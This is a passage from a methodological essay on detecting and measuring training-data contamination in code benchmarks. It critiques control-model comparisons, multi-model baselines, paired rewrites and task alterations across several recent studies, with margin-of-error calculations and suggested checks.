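They also conclude that leakage is not a primary concern for this task, but the data can't show that. The percentages imply that only about 64 of the 509 paths came from the later programs, so the difference in differences has a margin of error of 10 to 15 points, depending on how often the models fail on the same paths. Recall could also plausibly help, because the paths came from running the example inputs in LeetCode's problem descriptions. A model that remembered the description could give the example input without reasoning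 about the program. If the newer problems had spread less widely by the time the controls were trained, part of the controls' drop could also come from lower exposure, and comparing o3-mini with them would hide the same effect in o3-mini.

### The same tasks in rarer languages

Researchers can compare one model's answers in several programming languages instead of using a second model. In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 721 LeetCode tasks from 2021 to 2025 in Java, Scala, Haskell and OCaml. LeetCode has no templates for Haskell or OCaml, so the researchers had to generate their own. Public solutions in those two languages are presumably rare.

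In Java, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 52.0% on tasks from before its cut-off date to 32.8% on later ones. In Scala, it fell from 35.8% to 21.6%, while in Haskell and OCaml it stayed low and stable. Lang and colleagues interpret this as possible contamination in Java and Scala and limited training data in Haskell and OCaml. The tasks are the same in every language, so if the newer ones were simply harder, the pass rate should have fallen in all four. Relative to Haskell and OCaml, the difference in differences is about 19 points for Java and 14 for Scala.

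A floor effect could produce the same pattern. If a model fails nearly everything in a language, harder tasks can't lower its score much. But GPT-4o's overall pass rate was 27.2% in Haskell and 36.2% in OCaml, which is almost as high as its 38.8% in Scala. In Java, its odds of success fell by 55%. The same drop in odds would have lowered the pass rate from 36% to 20% in OCaml and from 27% to 14% in Haskell, so both had room to fall.

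Compilation errors don't explain the stable rates either. About 21% of GPT-4o's programs in Haskell and OCaml failed to compile, compared with 6% in Java. If those failures were unrelated to the task's age, they would have reduced a 19-point drop only to about 16 points.

Exposure is therefore a better explanation than a floor effect, at least for OCaml. But a model that remembers a Java or Python solution knows the algorithm, which should help it in OCaml too. Lang and colleagues found that 63% of GPT-4o's Haskell programs and 42% of its OCaml programs contain patterns typical of languages like Java. For contamination to explain the results, the benefit would have to come mostly from recalling code in the same language.

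The numbers are also uncertain. Both of the quoted Scala rates are below the overall rate of 38.8%, so they can't be averages over all tasks before and after the cut-off. The study divides the tasks into six periods, and the quoted rates probably come from two of them. With an average of 120 tasks per period, the drop in Java would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The study shows results by period for Haskell and OCaml only in a chart, and it doesn't check whether the mix of easy, medium and hard tasks changed.

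Lang and colleagues already have the data for a better test of contamination. They ran GPT-3.5 on the same tasks, and its training data ends in September 2021, before most of the tasks appeared. If its pass rate in Java fell over the same periods as GPT-4o's, the newer tasks are harder. If it didn't, the case for contamination would be much stronger, although GPT-3.5 solved only 22% of the Java tasks, so its pass rate couldn't fall as far.

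### Setting the expected score with many models

A single control may be unusual in some way, and it is rarely as strong as the model under test. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, used 20 reference models instead. They count a model as contaminated if its benchmark score is higher than its performance on similar items predicts, whatever its training data contained. The method has four steps:

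1. Choose a second set of items that tests the same skill, such as reworded or newly generated questions.
2. Run all the reference models on both sets and fit a smooth curve that gives the usual benchmark score for each score on the second set.
3. Read off the benchmark score that the curve predicts for the model under test, and subtract it from the actual score.
4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the items and the reference models to get a confidence bound.

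The curve matches models by rank, so a model that beats 70% of the reference models on the second set should also beat about 70% of them on the benchmark. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the second set, which predicts 37% on the benchmark. Its actual score is 72%, 35 points above the prediction. The two sets can differ in difficulty, and the reference models don't need to be as strong as the model under test, as long as some of them score in the same range.

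To test their method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure the true effect. They detected 98% of the contaminated models when the second set was newly generated questions, and their estimates tracked the true effects (r² = 0.94). They detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording when the second set was reworded questions. Among public models, they estimated an excess of 8 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and about 6 points for Yi-34B on two other benchmarks. None of the four benchmarks they tested contains code.

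One result shows how the assumption about ranks can fail. When the second set was MathQA, a different maths benchmark, the small model Phi-2 had an excess of 36 points on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the format rather than contamination, because GSM8K lets a model reason in writing before it answers, while MathQA requires an immediate choice. They suggest applying the method to HumanEval and SWE-bench, but the same problem would probably arise there, because a model can write short functions well but repair large repositories poorly without having seen HumanEval.

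Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate a difficulty for every item rather than one curve for the whole benchmark. In the simplest version, the chance p that model m solves item i depends on the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ_m − b_i

Subtracting the log-odds of success on two items cancels the model's ability, so the difference is the same for every model. A difference in differences in log-odds relies on this assumption. If an item is much easier for one model than the model's ability predicts, exposure is one possible reason. More flexible versions let items differ in how strongly success depends on ability, so the difference between two items is no longer the same for weak and strong models.

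The difficulty estimates also reflect exposure that most of the models share. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that contaminated multiple-choice questions had lower estimated difficulty and separated strong models from weak ones less well. Adjusting for those difficulties would remove part of the effect of exposure. *DualEval* (2026), which fitted an item response model to coding tasks and 18 models, found that items every model fails contribute essentially nothing to the ranking. Such failures show only that an item is too hard for the best model tested. If a newer model solves it, a researcher can't tell from the fit whether the reason is exposure or greater ability.

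Some signs of exposure depend less on difficulty. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) treats an unusually high chance of success for weak models as a possible sign of exposure. This might work well for code, because a program rarely passes a good set of tests by luck.

Agreement with wrong answer keys may be even stronger evidence of contamination. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions on which stronger models disagreed more with the official answer. One reward model, a model trained to rate other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the official answers that Land and Bikel judged wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The questions being easy can't explain this difference, but Land and Bikel note that either contamination or tuning towards the benchmarks could have caused it.

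Code benchmarks contain errors of this kind too. Riddell and colleagues print an MBPP solution for counting positive numbers that also counts zeros. If the problem's tests included a zero, a correct program would fail, and a model that passed might well have seen the solution.

### Finding a control for current models

Leading models were probably trained on much the same public code, so every candidate control may have been exposed to an old benchmark. A comparison between them then measures only the difference in their exposure. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their reference models. It also applies to the reanalysis of their data in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, which compared 47 public models with their median on four benchmarks. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a clear excess with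 both reworded and new questions. We would expect few excesses whether the models were all clean or all contaminated to the same degree.

Old models are more likely to be unexposed, but they are often too weak for a useful comparison. The same reanalysis grouped 69 models by whether they were released before or after each benchmark, and the unexposed group consisted of a few old models with low scores. For GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure was 1.7 in log-odds with one way of averaging over items and −0.8 with another. The estimate was stable only for a benchmark released midway through the models' release dates, because exposed and unexposed models then overlapped in ability. For that benchmark, exposure multiplied the odds of success by about 1.3.

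Researchers can also create their own control by training one model with the items and another without them. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls this perhaps the most direct method. But training from scratch is so expensive that the extensive study it cites used models with only 124 million parameters. Fine-tuning an existing model is cheaper, but it shows less clearly what happens when a few copies of the items are scattered through a huge training set.

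*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) compared each model with itself, with and without exposure to the answers. Singh wrote 2,048 new SQL and Python tasks, each with four possible values to insert into a program. Only a private list determined which value was correct, so an unexposed model could do no better than guess. For each of two models, Singh trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One adapter in each pair learned the answers to half the tasks, and the other learned the rest. Each task therefore had an exposed and an unexposed score from the same underlying model, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancelled out.

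Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The direction of this effect is well established, but its size depends on the set-up. Singh repeated each answer record 32 times in training and ran the adapters at reduced scales of 0.28 to 0.44, so these figures can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks.

Comparing trained and untrained items within one model is simpler, but training on some items can also affect results on the others. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained two small models on half of a set of arithmetic questions and measured how much better they did on the original wording than on rewrites. In one model, this advantage rose by 2 points compared with a control trained on related questions. But the advantage was no larger on the trained half than on the other half, so comparing the two halves would not have revealed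 the effect. In a later experiment with four models, leaked questions gained 25 points over the others, so such a comparison can sometimes detect exposure.

For existing models, the most practical control is often an earlier model from the same developer. Suppose the earlier model's training data ends in January and the later one's in July. Items from February to June form the exposed group, and items from August onwards form the clean group. The later model may have been trained on the exposed group, while the earlier one was trained on neither group, except where items copy older code. The two models are also likely to be closer in ability than a current model and one from several years ago.

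With 384 items per group and pass rates near 35%, the difference in differences has a margin of error of 9.5 points if the models' answers are independent. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is 6.7 points, the same as for a single model's gap. Researchers can also test the assumption that both models find the same items equally hard by splitting the items from August onwards into an older and a newer half. Neither model has seen these items, so a clear difference in differences between the halves would mean that the assumption is wrong.

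## Rewriting the same tasks

Researchers can rewrite the exposed items and compare a model's result on each original with its result on the rewritten version, so they don't need to find a second group of equally hard items. This is called a paired design. Both versions pose nearly the same problem, so most differences that could distort the comparison cancel, including ones that nobody measured. If the rewriting leaves the model with nothing to recall, the rewritten items serve as the clean group.

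Any difference in difficulty between the original and rewritten tasks then comes from the rewriting, so a paired comparison is only as reliable as the evidence that this difference is small. If exposure to the originals still helps the model on some rewritten tasks, the score gap between the two versions understates the effect of exposure.

Pairing also reduces the margin of error, because items that a model solves in both versions or in neither add almost no noise. Suppose that, of n items, the model solves b only in the original form and c only in the rewritten form. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its 95% margin of error is

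1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 384 items, of which 30 were solved only as originals and 10 only as rewrites, the gap in pass rates is 5.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. For two separate groups of 384 items with pass rates near 35%, the margin of error was 6.7 points.

### Renaming parts of identifiers

In *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025, presented at the software testing conference ISSTA in October 2026), Yang, Lin and colleagues applied this design to two older models with public training data, LLaMA-33B and StarCoder-15.5B. For each task, they took 100 items from a model's training data and rewrote them by hand. They replaced only parts of programmer-chosen names, such as changing `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`, and made matching replacements in the task's input and expected output. Control flow, data types and logic stayed the same, so cyclomatic complexity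 can't have changed. Average code length changed by less than 4% in most sets. They then searched the training data for the renamed items and found no duplicates.

They distinguish four kinds of exposure, depending on which half of an item the model had seen.

| Condition | What the training data contained | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | The program to translate or summarise, without the answer | Translation, summarisation |
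| Output only | The program to be written, without the request | Translation, generation |
| Unpaired | Both halves, in separate places | Translation |
| Paired | Both halves, next to each other | Generation, summarisation |

In the first two conditions, the researchers wrote the missing half themselves, so the models can't have seen it. For the unpaired condition, they matched functions with the same name in two languages, filtered tens of millions of candidate pairs by structure, and chose 100 by hand for each task. The paired items are functions with their developers' original comments.

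Exposure raised scores only in the paired condition, where the models scored 5.62% to 21.82% higher on the originals than on the renamed versions for code generation, and 6.50% to 18.43% higher for summarisation. These percentages are relative. The scores measure similarity to a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and the gaps are 0.7 to 2.6 points for generation and 0.8 to 7.5 points for summarisation. For example, the 21.82% gap is between 5.75 on the originals and 4.72 on the renamed versions.

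In the other three conditions, the relative differences ranged from −9.19% to 4.65%, and Yang and colleagues report none as significant. They conclude that seeing only half of an item, or both halves separately, does not inflate scores.

### The other conditions as a placebo

The three null results are also evidence against the possibility that renaming makes any program harder, for example because `fieldIdentifier` is a less natural name than `fieldName`. The researchers made the same kind of change in all four conditions, so if renaming alone lowered scores, it should have lowered them in those three as well.

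The table compares the two kinds of condition for StarCoder. It uses CodeBLEU for generation and ROUGE-L for summarisation, where ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The placebo is the output-only condition for generation and the input-only condition for summarisation.

| Task | Placebo, original | Placebo, renamed | Gap | Paired, original | Paired, renamed | Gap |
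|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Java | 48.61 | 51.07 | −2.46 | 27.06 | 25.20 | 1.86 |
| Generation, Python | 37.77 | 38.20 | −0.43 | 10.56 | 9.32 | 1.24 |
| Summarisation, Java | 36.67 | 36.13 | 0.54 | 47.87 | 40.42 | 7.45 |
| Summarisation, Python | 34.45 | 34.02 | 0.43 | 24.33 | 21.32 | 3.01 |

The contrast is large for summarisation. After renaming, StarCoder's score fell by about half a point when it had seen only the code, and by 3 to 7 points when it had seen the code with its comment. However, the researchers changed less of the code in the placebo, about 16% of tokens against 29% in the paired condition across both models and languages. They changed more of the descriptions in the placebo, 43% against 26%.

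The generation results are weaker because the placebo gaps are about as large as the paired ones, though in the opposite direction. The task descriptions also differed. In the placebo, the researchers wrote them, and they averaged 87 tokens for Java and 217 for Python. The paired condition used developers' comments, which averaged 29 and 36. A long description probably gives the model more information about which names to use. With a short one, the model has to guess, and it would more often guess the natural names that the original programmer chose. CodeBLEU rewards matching names, so renaming the reference could lower the score even for a model that has memorized nothing. Tests that run the code would not have this problem, as long as the prompt gives the function's name.

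Renaming could also change scores in the placebo conditions. When LLaMA translated Python to Java in the unpaired condition, it scored 24.80 on the originals and 26.54 on the renamed versions, with standard deviations of less than 0.1 between runs. Renaming somehow raised the score on those 100 items by 1.7 points, as much as it lowered scores in some of the paired comparisons.

These conditions also cannot establish both that renaming is neutral and that partial exposure has no effect, because each conclusion assumes the other. A small benefit from partial exposure could be offset by renamed items that happened to be easier. Renaming items that the models had never seen in any form would resolve this.

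In another experiment, which involved no renaming, Yang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, some with the test items in the training data and some without, and gave both the same test. On translation from Java to C#, the models that had seen the paired items scored 41.48 on CodeBLEU and the others 10.00. After fine-tuning on the task's own training set, the scores were 34.04 and 33.97. Heavy fine-tuning had erased the advantage, so a zero gap in a fine-tuned model is weak evidence of what its pre-training data contained. Yang and colleagues tested partial exposure in GPT-2 only after such fine-tuning, so this experiment can't resolve the circularity.

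### What five runs can show

Yang and colleagues ran each model five times on each version and compared the two sets of five scores with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether scores in one set tend to rank higher. They describe the test as two-sided, meaning it checks for a difference in either direction.

The reported p-values don't fit that description. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to split ten scores into two sets of five. The smallest possible p-value, which occurs when every score in one set is higher than every score in the other, is 1/252 (0.004) in a one-sided test and 2/252 (0.008) in a two-sided test. The paper reports 0.004 for four of the 16 paired comparisons, which is possible only if the test was one-sided.

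The use of a one-sided test matters most for generation, where five of the eight comparisons, including all four for Java, have a p-value of 0.048. In a two-sided test this would be 0.095, which is not significant at the 5% level. The summarisation results would stay significant. The one-sided test also explains why LLaMA's translation score has a p-value of 1.000 despite rising clearly.

A more basic problem is that the five runs use the same 100 items. Averaging them reduces only the randomness in the model's answers, which was already small at a temperature of 0.1. To judge whether another 100 items would produce the same gap, the researchers would need to compare each original with its own renamed version and measure how much the differences vary. If the differences in ROUGE-L had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error with 100 items would be 3.9 points. StarCoder's 7.45-point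 gap for Java would be well above that margin, but LLaMA's 2.27-point gap for Python would fall within it.

The consistency of the paper's results is better evidence than its p-values. The paper tested two models on two tasks in two languages, which gives eight sets of 100 items, and the originals scored higher in all eight. If each set were equally likely to go either way, all eight would go the same way in 2 of 256 cases, or 0.8%. This test does sample new items. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, and the main doubt is whether renaming made the paired items harder.

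### Rewording contest problems

Renaming by hand takes a lot of work, so other researchers have a language model do the rewriting. *Test of Time* used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword the 400 LiveCodeBench problems mentioned at the start, which date from May 2023 to March 2024. The model was instructed to keep the algorithm, complexity and difficulty, but change the names, setting and test case values. In one of the paper's examples, a task about matching round brackets becomes one about square brackets. After the rewording, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse on problems from after their cut-off dates.

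Asking a model to preserve difficulty doesn't guarantee that it did, and the paper reports no measurement of difficulty before and after. At least three explanations fit the result:

- The new wording stopped the models from recalling old problems.
- o4-mini evened out the difficulty, for instance by clarifying confusing statements, which were more common among the newer problems.
- o4-mini put every problem into wording that language models find familiar, and the newer problems gained most.

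The first explanation predicts that scores on the older problems fell while scores on the newer ones stayed the same. The other two predict that scores on the newer problems rose. Separate average scores for the older and newer problems, in both original and reworded form, would help a lot in deciding between the explanations, but *Test of Time* gives the result only as a chart and discusses only the shape of the trend.

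Faulty rewrites are a smaller worry. o4-mini also changed the expected outputs, and an error there can make a problem impossible to solve. But errors that are equally common across dates would lower all the scores without removing the drop. If they affected a tenth of the problems, for example, a 30-point drop would only shrink to 27 points.

Some evidence for the first explanation comes from outside programming. The researchers took 40 scientific papers known to be in the training data of the open model OLMo 2 7B. For each paper, they made a fill-in-the-blank question that repeats the abstract and had a model write a new question based on the same paper. They used influence functions, which estimate how strongly each training document affected a given answer, to rank 10,000 training documents. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the new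 ones. Rewriting evidently weakens the link to the source. But a question that quotes a document will naturally be linked to it. The new questions also ask for something different from the quoted ones, whereas a reworded contest problem still asks for the same program.

An experiment with multiple-choice questions about news events is closer to rewording, and it gives a reason for doubt. Three models did worse on events from after their cut-off dates, by 2.65, 1.04 and 7.59 points. After o4-mini reworded the questions but not the answer options, the first model did 0.62 points worse on the newer events, the second, GPT-4, did 2.81 points better, and the third did 4.99 points worse. Rewording a question can't give a model knowledge of an event that took place after its training ended, so some drop should have remained in every case. Unless it was chance, GPT-4's gain suggests that the rewording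 made some of the newer questions easier to guess.

### Alterations that change the algorithm

In *ALGOBENCH*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) went much further than rewording by altering contest problems so that the old solution no longer works. One original problem asks for sums over parts of a fixed list, which a program can answer from running totals calculated once. The altered version asks for maximums and lets the list change between questions, which calls for a more elaborate data structure called a segment tree. From 300 source problems, they generated 1,212 candidates and kept 598. They kept a candidate only if the old reference solution failed on it and a new one agreed with a slow but reliable program on at least 1,000 small inputs.

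They then grouped the source problems by year of publication. The table gives GPT-4o's pass rates for the first and last year.

| | 2020 | 2024 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 82.4% | 63.8% | 18.6 |
| Altered versions | 44.2% | 40.7% | 3.5 |
| Difference | 38.2 | 23.1 | 15.1 |

The difference between the first two rows can't be a measure of how much performance can come from memorisation, although Song and colleagues treat it as one and call it the contamination gap. The difference is 23.1 points for problems from 2024, which GPT-4o can hardly have memorised because its training data ends in October 2023, according to Jain and colleagues. Those points must come almost entirely from the alterations making the problems harder, as they were meant to.

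The 15.1-point change in the gap is more informative. If the problems from 2020 were just easier, their altered versions should be easier too, but GPT-4o's scores on those hardly depend on the year. These scores are low, but not low enough to hide such a difference. On the original problems, GPT-4o's odds of success were 2.7 times as high for 2020 as for 2024. The same ratio would have put the altered versions at 23% in 2024 instead of 40.7%. This is what one would expect if GPT-4o remembered many of the older problems.

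This reading assumes that harder originals produce harder altered problems. If the alteration mostly determines the difficulty instead, scores on the altered versions will be flat across the years however hard the originals were, and easier problems in 2020 could explain the whole pattern. Some of the paper's results suggest that it does. The more the new algorithm differed from the old one, the less often models solved the altered problem, with a rank correlation of −0.67. In a small breakdown for GPT-4o-mini, the problems that needed the most different algorithms had the highest pass rate as originals (100%) and the lowest after alteration (25%). This is the opposite of what the reading assumes, though the group contains only four problems.

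The sample is probably too small as well. The paper doesn't give the number of problems per year, but if the 300 source problems were spread evenly over five years, there would be 60 per year. The 15.1 points would then have a margin of error of about 24 points if success on an original and on its altered version were unrelated, and about 17 points if they had a correlation of 0.5. GPT-4o's overall pass rate on the altered problems is 50.0% in one of the paper's tables and 72.7% in another, which covers only 11 problems. The age pattern is a reason to look for contamination in GPT-4o, but it can't show how many points contamination added.

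### Modified engineering tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, makes smaller changes to much larger tasks. It takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark of long software engineering jobs, and modifies what the program has to do or the model's starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in November with two current models, running each original task four times and each modified task twice.

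| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Modified tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that the models may be overfitted to specific benchmarks. They mainly mean that developers tune models towards a benchmark, for instance by training on similar tasks. This can raise scores even when the training data contains none of the benchmark's own items. So even if the drops are real, contamination may not be the cause.

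As for equal difficulty, the paper reports that MaxxBench's reference solutions and tests were updated to fit the changes. If the updated solutions pass the updated tests, the modified tasks are solvable, but they may still be harder than the originals, and the paper describes no check of this. Even a small change can make a task harder. For example, a model that misses the rule about filenames fails the whole task even if it does everything else correctly, and an unusual rule is easier to miss than a conventional one.

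The two models kept almost the same share of their original successes, 82% for DeepSeek and 81% for Kimi. Equal overfitting could explain this, but so could the modified tasks being harder for every model. Strong models whose training data ends in 2025 could serve as a control. DeepSWE appeared in 2026, so these models can't have seen it and developers can't have tuned them towards it. If they also lose about a fifth of their successes on the modified tasks, the modifications explain the drop.

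Chance probably doesn't explain drops this large, but that depends on task-by-task results that the paper doesn't print. A drop of 13.3 points is about 12 of the 89 tasks. If DeepSeek had lost 20 tasks and gained 8, the margin of error would be 11 points. It would be 13 points if the two sets of results were unrelated, as they would be for two separate groups of tasks.

### Errors that reveal the old task

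Wrong answers to a changed task can also show something that the pass rate doesn't, because a model that relies on memory will tend to answer the old version. Song and colleagues classified 400 of GPT-4o's failures on their altered problems by hand and found that 42.3% reused the original algorithm. This suggests habit, but the model may be applying the usual method for that type of problem rather than recalling the original. A programmer who has never seen the original could also try that method first.

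A model's use of rules that appear nowhere in the task is better evidence. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in 23.3% of its attempts. The earlier Kimi K3 never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a requirement, the newer model kept following the original requirement. Harder tasks would cause more failures, but they would not cause a model to follow a hidden requirement that the task contradicts.

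Qin and colleagues ran a similar test on Terminal-Bench 4.0. An automatic judge found apparent hidden requirements in the newer model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When they began the model's reasoning with a list of the instructions it had supposedly received, the counts were 34 of 66 for the newer model and 6 of 66 for its predecessor. In a task to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, the model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task mentions none of them.

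They also found that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent model from Baidu, writes out other HumanEval problems after answering the one in its prompt. It reproduced 96.3% of them in full, including the reference solutions, and even copied the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. A difference in difficulty can't explain a copied misspelling, so this is direct proof of exposure. To estimate the effect of exposure on the score, they counted every reproduced item as wrong, which lowered ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.66%. That is a lower limit on its score without exposure, because a strong model would solve many of these simple problems without having seen them. Rewriting the reproduced items and testing the model again would give an actual estimate.

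### What a rewrite needs

The weaknesses in these studies suggest some checks. Most of them cost little next to the rewriting itself.

1. **Run the tests on both versions.** The original reference solution should pass the original tests, and the rewritten solution should pass the rewritten ones. If only names or wording changed, an automatic translation of the old solution should pass too. Known wrong solutions should fail both sets of tests, because a rewrite can also make the tests more lenient.
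2. **Compare length and complexity item by item.** In one of the sets that Yang and colleagues used for summarisation, the average program grew from 57.9 to 64.0 tokens while the median rose by only one token, so a few programs must have become much longer. Averages would hide such changes if others happened to offset them. Equal complexity isn't enough on its own, as the readability rewrites of Xie and colleagues showed.
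3. **Run a control model on both versions.** Subtracting its gap from that of the model under test removes any change in difficulty that affects both models equally. If every available model may have seen the originals, they can apply the same rewriting procedure to new items that no model has seen. Any gap on those items comes from the rewriting.
4. **Keep every item in both versions.** If an item can't be rewritten, its original has to leave the comparison too, which apparently didn't happen in the refactoring comparison of Cao and colleagues. Researchers should also report how many items the model solved only as originals and how many only as rewrites, so that readers can calculate the margin of error.
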